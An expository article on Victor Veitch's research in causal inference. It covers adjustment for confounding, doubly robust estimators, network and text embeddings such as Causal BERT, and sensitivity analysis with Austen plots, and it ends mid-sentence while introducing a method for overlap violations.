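# Victor Veitch's work on causal inference with text and embeddings

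## Confounding, adjustment and embeddings: the background

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing would affect another. A good experiment usually settles such a question. Without one, analysts have to work from records of what people happened to do, and they need to know a good deal about the people or papers in those records. Victor Veitch's early work is about cases where that knowledge exists only in free text or in a network of friendships. In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) start by asking whether including a theorem in a paper makes a conference more likely to accept it.

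Veitch worked on quantum computing before moving to statistics. He took his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Daniel Roy, and did his first work on text and networks as a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia, in the groups of David Blei and Peter Orbanz. In July 2023 the University of Chicago's page *Victor Veitch* listed him as an assistant professor of statistics and data science there and a research scientist at Google. He did most of his later work while holding those two posts.

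### The theorem question with numbers

Simply comparing acceptance rates for papers with and without a theorem can give a misleading estimate of the theorem's effect. In an invented example, a conference receives 100 theory papers, 80 of which have a theorem, and 100 applied papers, 20 of which do. Reviewers accept 40% of the theory papers and 20% of the applied papers, whether or not they have a theorem.

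| Subject | Papers with a theorem | Accepted | Papers without | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Applied | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Both | 100 | 36 | 100 | 24 |

In the raw comparison, 36% of papers with theorems are accepted, against 24% of papers without. Adding a theorem would not improve a paper's chances, because the 12-point gap comes entirely from the mix of subjects. Papers with theorems are mostly theory papers, which are accepted more often whether or not they have a theorem. Subject is a confounder here, a common cause of the treatment T (having a theorem) and the outcome Y (acceptance). Adjustment means comparing papers within each subject and then averaging the differences. With or without a theorem, the acceptance rate is 40% for theory papers and 20% for applied papers, so the difference within each subject is zero, and so is the average.

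In the talk *Using Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, which uses the same example, Sridhar (2019) attributes the problem to confusing conditioning with intervening. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-notation distinguishes the two. E[Y | T=1] is the average outcome among papers that happen to have a theorem, which is 0.36. E[Y | do(T=1)] is the average if somebody put a theorem into every paper. It is 0.30, because half the papers are theory papers, which average 0.4, and half are applied papers, which average 0.2. The average under do(T=0) is also 0.30.

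The average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference between those last two quantities:

ATE = E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)]

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the same difference over only those papers that in fact have a theorem:

ATT = E[Y | do(T=1), T=1] − E[Y | do(T=0), T=1]

Both are zero in the invented case, but they can differ. Suppose a theorem raised a theory paper's chances from 40% to 50% and did nothing for applied papers. The ATE would be 5 points, because half of all papers are theory papers. The ATT would be 8 points, because 80 of the 100 papers with theorems are theory papers. Somebody thinking of requiring theorems from everyone needs the ATE, while the ATT shows whether the existing theorems helped. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei set up their theory for the ATT. The companion paper on social networks, *Using Embeddings to Correct for Unobserved Confounding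 in Networks* (Veitch, Wang and Blei, 2019), uses the ATE.

### What the analyst has to assume

Every paper has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if it includes a theorem and Y(0) if it does not, but only one of them occurs. For this reason, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, describe causal estimation as, in a sense, a missing data problem. Filling in the missing outcomes requires three assumptions, which Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) restate for work with text in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*.

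The most important assumption is that there is no unobserved confounding. Among papers with the same recorded confounders Z (here the subject), whether a paper has a theorem must be independent of Y(0) and Y(1). This would fail if careful authors both proved more theorems and wrote better papers, because theory papers with theorems would then tend to have more careful authors than theory papers without them. The assumption concerns outcomes that nobody saw, so the observed data alone cannot confirm it.

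Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that every kind of paper could either have a theorem or lack one. If all theory papers had theorems, there would be no theorem-free theory papers to compare them with, and any estimate for theory papers would have to be extrapolated from applied ones.

Consistency is the condition that the recorded outcome for a paper with a theorem is its Y(1), which requires "having a theorem" to be a single, well-defined treatment. A deep theorem and a decorative one may have different effects, and if nobody recorded which kind each paper had, Y(1) has no single value. The condition also fails when one unit's treatment affects another's outcome. Rosenbaum and Rubin mention units that compete for resources, and a conference with a fixed number of places seems similar, because one paper's theorem may push another paper out. The motivating example therefore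 already strains this condition somewhat. Randomizing the treatment secures the other two conditions but not this one.

With the assumptions in place, the derivation is short. For either treatment value a:

1. E[Y(a)] equals the average over Z of E[Y(a) | Z], which is just averaging in two stages.
2. E[Y(a) | Z] equals E[Y(a) | Z, T=a], because T has no further connection with the potential outcomes once Z is fixed.
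3. E[Y(a) | Z, T=a] equals E[Y | Z, T=a], because Y is Y(a) for units with T=a, and overlap guarantees that such units exist.

Subtracting the a=0 version from the a=1 version gives the adjustment formula:

ATE = E{ E[Y | Z, T=1] − E[Y | Z, T=0] }

The right-hand side contains no do(), so it can be computed from observational data. For the ATT, the outer average runs over treated units only.

### Q, g and two standard estimators

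In practice the analyst must estimate the effect from a finite sample. The outcome model, Q(t, z) = E[Y | T=t, Z=z], is the expected outcome given treatment and confounders. The propensity score, g(z) = P(T=1 | Z=z), is the probability of treatment given the confounders. In the example, Q is 0.4 for theory and 0.2 for applied work, with or without treatment, and g is 0.8 for theory and 0.2 for applied work. The analyst first fits an estimate Q̂, and possibly ĝ, with any good predictive model, then plugs the predictions into a fixed formula.

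The simplest such formula copies the adjustment formula directly, and uses the outcome model only:

ψ̂(Q) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Q̂(1, zᵢ) − Q̂(0, zᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of units. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of Q̂. In his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding calls sensitivity to the choice of outcome model the biggest problem with this approach, and adds that researchers can try many models and report whichever gives the effect they wanted.

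One can also estimate the effect with the propensity score instead of Q, by dividing each paper's outcome by the probability of the treatment the paper received. Theory papers without a theorem are scarce in the example, so this gives each of them more weight. Among papers with theorems, the weighted acceptances total 32/0.8 + 4/0.2 = 60 out of 200 papers, or 30%. Among papers without theorems, the total is again 8/0.2 + 16/0.8 = 60. The difference is zero, which is the true effect in the example.

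The augmented inverse probability of treatment weighted estimator (A-IPTW) combines the two. It begins with the outcome-only estimate and adds a weighted average of the outcome model's mistakes:

ψ̂(A) = ψ̂(Q) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ tᵢ/ĝ(zᵢ) − (1−tᵢ)/(1−ĝ(zᵢ)) ] × [ yᵢ − Q̂(tᵢ, zᵢ) ]

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is consistent (it converges on the true effect as data accumulate) if either the outcome model or the propensity model is. In the example, suppose the outcome model ignores subject and predicts 0.36 for every paper with a theorem and 0.24 for every paper without. The outcome-only estimate is then 0.12, the original mistake. Because this model predicts too few acceptances for theory papers and too many for applied ones, the correction term with the correct propensity model g is −0.12, which brings the estimate to the true effect of zero. Now suppose the outcome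 model is correct but the propensity model gives every paper a probability of one half. The outcome model's prediction errors average to zero within each group, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is again right. With both bad models, the estimate is 0.12.

The general reason is that the error is a product. For the average outcome under treatment, *A First Course in Causal Inference* derives the large-sample error as (in the notation used here)

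E{ [g(Z) − ĝ(Z)] / ĝ(Z) × [Q(1, Z) − Q̂(1, Z)] }

and the untreated side works the same way. If either bracketed difference is zero everywhere, the whole expression vanishes. If both are merely small, their product is smaller still, which is a real attraction for anyone whose Q̂ and ĝ come out of a neural network that is decent but not perfect. And when both models are consistent, no other estimator has lower variance in large samples.

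In small samples, dividing by ĝ can distort the estimate, since a treated unit with an estimated treatment probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Ding's textbook gives the example of a study of whether school meals change children's body mass index. Plain inverse weighting gives an estimate of −1.516, rescaling the weights to sum to one gives −0.156, and regression adjustments give values near zero. A-IPTW applies its weights only to the outcome model's errors, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Shi, Blei and Veitch (2019) found that A-IPTW consistently did worse than the plain outcome-only estimator in their experiments, despite its better theoretical properties.

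### When the confounder is in the text

So far Z has been a column with two values. Real submissions have no reliable label for subject, let alone writing quality, but they do have abstracts. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei assume that a document's words contain enough information to adjust for the confounding. With unlimited data, the analyst could adjust for the whole text in place of Z.

Adjusting directly for a paper's words does not work with limited data. Exact matching needs at least two papers with the same text, one with a theorem and one without, and no two abstracts are the same. Cruder descriptions hardly help. Recording only whether each of 20 chosen words appears allows more than a million combinations, while the PeerRead collection that Veitch, Sridhar and Blei use in their experiments has 11,778 papers. A regression on word counts avoids exact matching, but it has to estimate a coefficient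 for each of thousands of words, many of them rare, and it will pick up chance patterns along with real ones. Veitch and his coauthors describe the result as a high-variance estimator, which may be right on average but can be far from the truth in any one sample.

Most of an abstract's content has nothing to do with confounding. Two papers on the same subject can share almost no phrases, so the analyst needs a much shorter description that places them close together. An embedding is one such description. It is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a model learns to assign to a word, a document or a person in a network. A language model can learn embeddings by predicting words hidden from it during training. Predicting them well requires a compact summary of the surrounding text, which analysts can then use for other purposes. A topic model produces an embedding that is easier to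 interpret, in which each number is the share of the document that belongs to one topic. For a social network, a model may be trained to predict who is linked to whom, so that people with similar connections tend to receive similar embeddings.

Any such compression loses information, and if it loses the confounder, adjustment fails. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed in 1983 how much information is enough for ordinary covariates. They proved that if adjusting for Z removes the confounding, then adjusting for the single number g(Z) removes it too.

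Adding a third subject to the example illustrates this. Suppose there are 100 robotics papers, 20 of them with a theorem, and reviewers accept half of the papers with a theorem and half of those without. Robotics and applied papers then have the same propensity score, 0.2, so the result allows the analyst to pool them and ignore which subject each paper belongs to. Of the 40 pooled papers with a theorem, reviewers accept 4 + 10 = 14, or 35%. Of the 160 without, they accept 16 + 40 = 56, also 35%. The comparison is still fair, even though reviewers accept robotics papers far more often than applied ones, because each subject makes up half of both groups.

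The proof uses the same reasoning. By the assumption of no unobserved confounding, every unit with a score of, say, 0.2 had a 0.2 chance of treatment whatever its potential outcomes. Within that group, treatment is therefore independent of the potential outcomes, which is what adjustment requires. Rosenbaum and Rubin also showed that the propensity score is the coarsest summary that balances the covariates between treated and untreated units, so any summary that merges units with different scores loses the balance.

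Shi and colleagues conclude that information which predicts the outcome but not the treatment is effectively noise for adjustment. They add that keeping this information may still reduce the variance of the estimate when outcomes are very variable and the sample is small.

The 1983 result does not supply the propensity score itself, which is almost always unknown outside a randomized experiment. Rosenbaum and Rubin pointed out that estimating it by the proportion of treated units at each value of the covariates gives zero or one almost everywhere, unless the covariates take very few values, so "some modelling will be required". Abstracts are the extreme case because each occurs only once, so a usable propensity score requires a model that can identify similar papers even when they are worded differently.

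## 2019–2020: Network and text embeddings as substitutes for confounders

The standard estimators use a confounder only through the predictions made from it, Q̂ and ĝ. An analyst can therefore adjust for age without observing it, if other data contain the same information about treatment and outcome that age would provide. In February 2019, Veitch and his co-authors applied this idea to both the links of a social network and the words of a document in *Using Embeddings to Correct for Unobserved Confounding*. The work then became two papers, one on networks and one on text.

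### Adjusting for a network without modelling it

The obvious way to use a network is to reconstruct people's hidden attributes from it and then adjust for them. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, did this to study whether friends change each other's behaviour. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, makes this difficult because it makes friends behave alike even if neither influences the other. The method works under either of two models of how links form. In a stochastic block model, everyone belongs to a hidden community, and the chance of a link depends only on the two people's communities. In a latent space model, everyone has a position in an unobserved space, and people closer together are more likely to be friends. The analyst estimates the communities or positions and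 adds them to a regression.

Shalizi and McFowland proved that the resulting estimates converge on the true influence, and that under the block model the bias shrinks exponentially as the network grows. They acknowledge that the network must follow one of the two models exactly, and that the analyst must know which. For the block model, the analyst must also know the number of communities. For the other, the analyst must know the geometry of the space and how distance affects the chance of a link. The effects in the regression must be linear or at least additive. The proof does not cover hidden attributes that are partly continuous and partly categorical.

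In the network paper, Veitch and colleagues assume that an embedding method can predict treatment and outcome well. They do not rely on a generative model of the network because, they argue, no such model captures the structure of real networks. They also take on an easier causal question, the effect of a person's treatment on their own outcome, assuming that friends do not influence each other.

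Each person i gets a vector λᵢ, which starts out arbitrary and changes during training. The analyst sets aside one group of people, I₀, and chooses the vectors and the prediction models together so as to minimize

Σ (yᵢ − Q̃(tᵢ, λᵢ))² + Σ CE(tᵢ, g̃(λᵢ)) + Σ CE(linkᵢⱼ, σ(λᵢ·λⱼ))

The first sum penalizes errors in predicting the outcome, and the second penalizes errors in predicting the treatment. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. The last sum runs over pairs of people. For each pair, it takes the inner product of their vectors, λᵢ·λⱼ, and the function σ turns the result into a probability that the two are friends. In practice, the algorithm trains on small pieces of the network, which it samples by random walks from friend to friend.

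The outcome and treatment sums leave out the people in I₀, but the link sum includes everyone. So each person in I₀ gets an embedding from their friendships alone, and the model predicts their outcome and treatment without having trained on either. The analyst puts these predictions into an estimator such as A-IPTW, repeats the process with each group set aside in turn, and averages the results.

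### Why crude predictions can be enough

Theorem 5.1 of the network paper gives conditions under which this A-IPTW estimate is approximately normal around the true effect, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The conditions are:

- The hidden attributes Z include every common cause of treatment and outcome, and nobody's treatment affects anyone else's outcome.
- Overlap holds, and so do some standard limits on how extreme the outcomes can be.
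- The predictions from the embeddings converge on the true Q and g for some summary of Z that is sufficient for adjustment.
- The error in Q̃ multiplied by the error in g̃ shrinks faster than 1/√n.
- The embeddings of different people are only weakly dependent on each other.

The condition on the product makes the method practical, because neither model has to be very accurate on its own. With 10,000 people, 1/√n is 0.01. If Q̃ and g̃ are each off by about 0.05, the product of their errors is 0.0025, well below 0.01. In general, it is enough for each error to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, which is 0.1 for 10,000 people. The theorem doesn't require the faster rate of a simple regression, which a model that has to learn a separate vector for every person may never reach.

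Weak dependence is the price of training all the embeddings on one network. Veitch and colleagues say that it holds empirically.

The most important condition is that the embedding converges on a sufficient summary, because this allows it to replace the confounder. Analysts cannot confirm this from data. Veitch and colleagues ask them to judge it from experience with embedding methods and from trials on semi-synthetic data, and do not expect it to hold exactly. Because the theorem assumes this condition, it does not show whether any particular embedding has captured the confounding.

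### The Pokec experiments

For their own trial they used Pokec, a Slovak social network, taking 79,000 users from three neighbouring districts with 1.3 million links between them. They chose one recorded attribute at a time (district, age or the date of joining) as the confounder, divided it into three levels, and hid it from the method. The probability of treatment was 0.15, 0.5 or 0.85, depending on the level. The simulated outcome was

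yᵢ = tᵢ + β(g(zᵢ) − 0.5) + noise

so the true effect is 1.0, and β sets the strength of the confounding. If the three levels were equally common, treated users would have an average g of about 0.66 and untreated users about 0.34. With β = 10, the raw comparison would then be too high by about 3.3, which is close to what happened.

| Estimate with strong confounding (truth 1.0) | District | Age | Join date |
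|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.51 | 4.34 | 4.03 |
| Block model, then regression | 3.22 | 4.06 | 3.73 |
| Embeddings trained on links only | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.16 |
| Joint training, A-IPTW | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.26 |
| Joint training, outcome model only | 1.75 | 2.77 | 2.41 |

With A-IPTW, joint training removes about 70% of the bias when district is the confounder, but less than 30% for age or join date. Veitch and colleagues had expected district to have the strongest connection with the network. An estimate of 3.40 is still far from the true effect of 1.0, and outside a simulation an analyst couldn't tell from the output that it was wrong.

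Embeddings trained only to predict links, and then frozen, did no better than making no adjustment. They evidently did not keep the information needed for adjustment, even though the same links helped when the embeddings were also trained on the treatment and outcome.

The outcome-only estimator usually came closest to the truth, despite having weaker theoretical guarantees than A-IPTW. The authors attribute this to the network not carrying all the information about the confounders, which violates the theorem's assumptions, and note that robust estimators were already known to perform poorly in such cases. But the outcome-only estimates were less stable. With weak confounding by district, the estimate was 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.25 across the ten groups, compared with 1.09 and 0.02 for A-IPTW.

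A further simulation supports this explanation. Veitch and colleagues built a propensity score from two parts, one fully predictable from the network and one of random noise unrelated to it, and varied the mixture. Targeted minimum loss estimation, a robust estimator related to A-IPTW, did best when there was no noise, while the outcome-only estimator did best when there was a substantial share of it. Adjusting for the network helped even when some of the confounding lay outside it. An analyst with real data does not know the mixture, and so does not know which estimator to prefer.

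### Influence between friends

The 2019 method assumes there is no contagion, which is often what people most want to study in a social network. Cristali and Veitch (2022) dropped that assumption in *Using Embeddings for Causal Estimation of Peer Influence in Social Networks*. The treatment is a summary of what a person's friends did, such as the share who were vaccinated. The method estimates what the average outcome would be if the analyst could set everyone's treatment while keeping the network the same. The embedding must capture enough about a person that, given the embedding and the friends' treatment, the links provide no further information about that person's outcome.

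On Pokec, again with a true effect of 1 and strong confounding, the estimate fell from 7.40 to 1.17 for district, from 4.90 to 1.11 for age and from 4.81 to 1.10 for join date. These results are much better than those from 2019, probably because the new problem suits the method. A person's hidden attributes can be related to their friends' treatments only through who their friends are, which the embedding is built to describe. In the earlier experiments, age affected a person's own treatment directly, including any part of age that the friendships didn't reflect.

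When there was no confounding by district, the method's estimate was 0.84, compared with 0.99 without adjustment, so adjusting unnecessarily did some harm. Cristali and Veitch also concede that there is "no firm guarantee" that an embedding method does what it should, and they have no valid confidence intervals. Fatemi and Zheleva (2023), in *Contagion Effect Estimation Using Proximal Embeddings*, add that the method does not address differences in make-up between the treated and untreated groups.

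Later work has tried to better justify the choice of network controls. Leung and Loupos (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks for Causal Inference Under Network Confounding*, point out that many methods produce node embeddings and that an analyst still has to justify choosing one. They use graph neural networks, which compute each person's embedding from those of their neighbours, and justify this with a model in which influence fades with distance in the network. The model lets friends affect both a person's treatment and their outcome, but the method assumes that the recorded attributes and the network together account for all the confounding. Starck (2025), in *Improving control over unobservables with network data*, allows hidden confounders and uses friends as comparison groups for one another. His proofs of consistency require that people form links with others who resemble them in the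 hidden attributes, and that they become choosier as the network grows. This model is less restrictive than Shalizi and McFowland's, but it again relies on assumptions about how friendships form.

### Causal BERT and the causal topic model

In the text paper, Veitch and colleagues apply the same recipe to documents. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns its embeddings by predicting masked words. Causal BERT continues this training with two more tasks, so the loss for document i, with words wᵢ, is

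(yᵢ − Q̃(tᵢ, λᵢ))² + CE(tᵢ, g̃(λᵢ)) + (loss from predicting masked words in wᵢ)

For a yes-or-no outcome such as acceptance, cross-entropy replaces the squared error. Each Pokec user had a free vector λᵢ, but here the model computes λᵢ from the document's words, so it can embed a new abstract immediately.

Predicting masked words pushes the model to keep features that describe language in general. Without this task, a model as large as BERT could easily memorize the treatments and outcomes of a few thousand papers. Veitch and colleagues also argue that information with no linguistic relevance is causally irrelevant. That seems reasonable for peer review, since reviewers presumably respond to an abstract's meaning and style more than to accidents of wording.

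The causal topic model's loss has the same outcome and treatment terms but uses a different model of language. A neural network estimates the document's mixture of topics from its words, where each topic is a list of words with probabilities. The third term of the loss measures how well that mixture accounts for the words. Unlike BERT, a topic model ignores word order.

### When a text embedding is sufficient

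Theorem 3.1 of the text paper shows that if adjusting for the whole text W would give the correct ATT, so will adjusting for an embedding λ(W) that retains any one of the following:

One sufficient summary is the pair of expected outcomes, Q(0, W) and Q(1, W). Once these are fixed, the rest of the text adds no information about the average outcome under either treatment, so it can differ between treated and untreated papers without biasing the comparison. Suppose the invented conference from the background section also receives 100 vision papers, 50 of them with a theorem, and accepts 40% of papers in both fields, with or without a theorem. Pooling the two fields gives 52 acceptances among 130 papers with a theorem and 28 among 70 without. Both rates are 40%, so the comparison is fair even though theorems are much more common in theory papers.

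The propensity score g(W) also suffices, by Rosenbaum and Rubin's result, and an embedding can retain even less than either of these summaries. Some predictors of acceptance may be unrelated to theorems, such as a fashionable application that appears equally often in papers with and without them. The embedding can omit these predictors and keep only the probability of treatment given the two expected outcomes. Among papers that share this probability, knowing whether a paper has a theorem gives no further information about its expected outcomes, so the two groups are comparable. Alternatively, the embedding can keep only the part of the propensity score that predicts the outcome. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, show that for a test based on correlations, it is enough if what the embedding misses about the treatment is uncorrelated with what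 it misses about the outcome. However, every embedding they tried on model-generated text left some bias.

These results explain why the model is trained to predict treatment and outcome, but they do not show that training succeeds. By Theorem 3.2, the final estimate converges to the true ATT if the learned predictions converge to the correct ones for some sufficient embedding, and if small errors in those predictions change the estimate only slightly. As with networks, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the embedding is sufficient. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for networks, because consistency alone does not provide confidence intervals.

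### The PeerRead and Reddit simulations

Veitch and colleagues tested both models on real documents with simulated outcomes. In the PeerRead data, the treatment was whether a paper contained a theorem, and the hidden confounder was whether its title contained a buzzword such as "deep" or "neural". In the Reddit data, about 90,000 comments, the treatment was the author's gender label, and the confounder was the forum where the comment appeared. They varied the strength of the confounding and, on Reddit, the amount of noise in the outcome.

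The paper says that its methods give the "most accurate causal estimate in all settings", but its tables contradict this. On Reddit with weak confounding and high noise, the true effect is 1.00 and the unadjusted estimate is 0.99, while Causal BERT's two estimates are 1.50 and 2.07. There was almost no bias to remove, so fitting a large model to noisy outcomes mostly added error. Something similar happened when Cristali and Veitch adjusted for confounding that did not exist.

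A result on PeerRead is harder to excuse because it occurs under strong confounding, where adjustment should help most. The true effect is 0.03 and the unadjusted estimate is 0.16, but the causal topic model gives 0.32, which more than doubles the error. The tables do support the narrower claim that embeddings adapted to the treatment and outcome generally improve on related embeddings without that adaptation. However, someone with one dataset and no known answer cannot tell whether theirs is an exception.

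As in the network paper, Veitch and colleagues also simulated cases where the data captured only part of the confounding. Adjusting for the text reduced the bias but could not remove the part caused by confounding missing from the text.

### Theorems, buzzwords and gender labels

In the real acceptance decisions, the acceptance rate is 21 percentage points higher for papers with a theorem than for papers without one. Adjusting for the abstract reduces the difference to 16 to 18 points, depending on the method. Papers with a buzzword in the title have an advantage of 8 points before adjustment and a disadvantage of about 3 points after it, so the apparent benefit of a buzzword seems to come from the kind of paper that uses one.

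The true effects are unknown, and an abstract may contain too little information for the adjustment or too much. It may not show how well known the authors are or how sound the proofs are, and later work has examined how strong such hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. Abstracts also sometimes reveal the treatment, for example by announcing a proof at the start, which threatens overlap. Authors normally write the abstract after proving the theorem, so if the theorem makes the abstract more impressive and reviewers like it for that reason, adjusting for the abstract removes part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

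The same issue of timing affects the question about gender labels, which Veitch and colleagues also studied using real Reddit popularity scores. A person's gender comes before their comment and may influence its subject or tone, so adjusting for the text captures, at best, the effect of readers seeing the label on a comment with the same content. Gender's overall effect on popularity, including through what people choose to write about, would require a different estimate.

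## 2020–2026: Hidden confounding, overlap and later tests

Adjusting for abstracts leaves some bias if the abstracts don't show a confounder, such as how well known the authors are. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce a bias of a given size. Someone who knows the field can then judge whether such a confounder is likely. *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) made this analysis possible for effects estimated with any machine-learning model.

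### Imbens's method and the Beta model

They start from a method that the economist Guido Imbens published in 2003. Imbens supposed a hidden confounder U that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A logistic regression describes how U and the recorded covariates X affect the chance of treatment, and a linear regression describes how they affect the outcome. The coefficient of U is α in the first regression and δ in the second. The analyst can't estimate α and δ because U is unobserved, but once the analyst chooses values for them, the data determine everything else, including a corrected treatment effect.

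The drawback is that the two regressions have to model both the recorded data and the hidden confounder. Someone who estimated Q̂ and ĝ with a random forest or a language model would have to use simple regressions for the sensitivity analysis, so the analysis would apply to a different estimate from the one they reported.

Veitch and Zaveri noticed that one can solve Imbens's treatment equation for U and substitute the result into the outcome equation. U then affects the outcome only through the probability of treatment. So the analyst needs to model only how far the hidden confounding moves that probability, and can ignore whether it consists of one variable or twenty. Write g(X) for the propensity score based on the recorded covariates, and g̃ for the true one, which also depends on U. Their model is

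g̃ given X ~ Beta( g(X)(1/α − 1), (1 − g(X))(1/α − 1) )

This is a distribution over probabilities with mean g(X) and variance α·g(X)(1 − g(X)). The parameter α, which now runs from 0 to 1, measures the confounder's influence on treatment. Among people whose recorded propensity is one half, the true propensities are all close to one half when α is close to 0, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 when α is 1/3, and almost all close to 0 or 1 when α is close to 1. Among people with the same covariates, α is also the difference in average true propensity between those who received the treatment and those who did not. With g = 1/2 and α = 0.1, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45.

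For the outcome, the model adds one term to the analyst's own prediction:

E[Y | T, X, U] = Q(T, X) + δ × ( logit g̃ − E[logit g̃ | X, T] )

Here logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). The added term averages to zero among people with the same treatment and covariates, so the model is compatible with any Q and g. This means the analyst can do the sensitivity analysis afterwards, using only the predictions from models already fitted, and Causal BERT produces such predictions like any other model. (None of the examples in the paper uses text, though.)

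Since δ has no natural scale, Veitch and Zaveri replace it with a partial R². This is the share of the variation in the outcome that U would explain, out of what treatment and recorded covariates leave unexplained.

### How much bias a given strength produces

The paper's formula for the bias contains four digamma functions, but these cancel in pairs, leaving

size of bias = |δ| × α/(1 − α) × E[ 1 / ( g(X)(1 − g(X)) ) ]

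With g = 1/2 for everyone, the last factor is 4. If the hidden confounder has a partial R² of 0.1, the bias is about 0.21 residual standard deviations when α = 0.1 and about 0.52 when α = 0.5. For a test score with a residual standard deviation (the typical size of the outcome model's errors) of about 10 points, the bias would be about 2 points when α = 0.1 and 5 points when α = 0.5. The bias grows more slowly than α because, with partial R² fixed, a confounder that moves the propensity further explains the same share of the outcome with a smaller δ. Partial R² has no sign, so the calculation gives only the size of the bias.

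An Austen plot has α on one axis and partial R² on the other. The analyst picks a bias large enough to change the conclusion, often one equal to the whole estimated effect, and draws a curve through all the combinations of α and partial R² that would produce it. Only a hidden confounder on or above the curve could change the conclusion.

The plot also shows the strength of the recorded covariates, to help the analyst judge what is plausible. The analyst places age on the plot, for example, by refitting both models without it. Its partial R² is the proportional fall in the outcome model's squared error when age is added back. Its α is 1 minus the ratio of the average ĝ(1 − ĝ) with age to the average without it. If these averages are 0.20 and 0.24, α is about 0.17. Veitch and Zaveri recommend removing related covariates as a group, because if income, location and race carry much of the same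 information, removing only one makes little difference, and each would look weaker than it is.

Veitch and Zaveri tried the method on three questions. The first was the effect of a job-training programme on earnings, for which a randomized experiment gives about $1,800. In the experimental data, only a confounder much stronger than any recorded covariate could have caused a bias of $1,000. When they replaced the experiment's control group with people from a national income survey, several of the recorded covariates were strong enough to cause that much bias if left out. Dropping people who had earned more than $5,000 before the programme made the comparison much more robust. These results agree with Imbens's, although Veitch and Zaveri used random forests.

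The second question was whether combining medications lowers diastolic blood pressure. The estimated effect was about 2 units. A hidden confounder as strong as age could account for all of it, but no other covariate was nearly that strong. The third question was whether attending child development centres raised the IQ of premature infants with low birth weight. No recorded group of covariates was strong enough to reverse the conclusion.

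Veitch and Zaveri expect the method to tend to overestimate bias, because it does not allow a confounder's effects to cancel out. For example, if both the young and the old avoid a blood-pressure drug, leaving out age biases the estimate less than age's overall strength as a confounder suggests. To check this, they removed a recorded covariate from each dataset and compared the model's predicted bias with the change in the estimate.

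| Study | Covariate removed | Estimate with it | Estimate without it | Change | Predicted size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training (restricted sample) | Education | 2,509 | 1,983 | 526 | 987 |
| Blood pressure | Age | −2.33 | −2.86 | 0.53 | 1.91 |
| Child IQ | Socioeconomic group | 12.72 | 13.35 | −0.63 | 0.75 |

The prediction is larger in magnitude in all three cases, but only slightly so in the IQ study, and three cases are limited support for a general claim.

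### Can recorded covariates serve as yardsticks?

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett objected to this kind of comparison, and Veitch and Zaveri discuss the objection in their paper. The analyst wants to know how strong U is once the model includes age and everything else, but the plot shows how strong age is when U is missing. These can differ even if age and U play identical roles. Suppose each makes treatment more likely. Young people who received the treatment then probably had a high U, since something other than age led to their treatment. Comparing people with the same treatment therefore creates a link between age and U, which distorts the measured strength of age. An analyst who believes U resembles age and sees that age lies below the curve may wrongly conclude that U is harmless.

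Veitch and Zaveri accept the point but doubt that it matters much in practice. If the missing variable is related to a recorded one, as wealth is to race, leaving it out usually makes the recorded one look stronger, so the analysis errs towards caution. They advise using the plots only for conclusions that would be obvious to an expert. They also advise distrusting the plots when a strong confounder is probably missing, which is also when an analyst most needs a sensitivity analysis.

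Later methods make fewer assumptions about the confounder or require less of the reader. According to *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, Cinelli and Hazlett expressed the possible bias through partial R² values in a linear regression, and Chernozhukov and colleagues (2022) extended the bounds to flexible regressions. These bounds cover any confounder of the stated strength, so they do not need the Beta distribution.

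*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) uses only a published estimate and its confidence interval. If the interval for a benefit starts at 6 percentage points, hidden factors would have to account for a 6-point difference before the interval included zero. By the same reasoning, ignoring sampling error, the theorem estimate of 16 to 18 points would fall to zero only if theorem papers had an advantage of that size from something the abstracts don't show, such as famous authors.

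Even a large estimated effect can be due to hidden confounding, however. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study in which terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than similar patients who did not, with a confidence interval of 100 to 220 days. Randomized trials later found no effect. The study had not recorded the stage of the disease or where it had spread. An Austen plot of that study could have been just as misleading, because its benchmarks for hidden confounding would have come from the weaker covariates the study recorded.

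### When the text reveals the treatment

An abstract that announces a proof can threaten overlap, and overlap fails completely if the treatment is a property of the text itself, such as whether a complaint is polite. The full text then determines the treatment, so the propensity score given that text is 0 or 1, and A-IPTW divides by zero.

In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove that the share of documents with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most ten times the lowest achievable error rate in guessing the treatment. If a classifier can guess the treatment with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of documents are in that range. Causal BERT is exposed to this lack of overlap because it is trained partly to predict the treatment from the text.

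Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, keep only the part of the text that helps to predict the outcome. The words "please" and "thank you" show that a complaint is polite. But if readers respond only to the politeness they perceive, then once the analyst knows that the complaint is polite, these words say nothing more about how soon the company will reply. The subject of the complaint does. The method has four steps:

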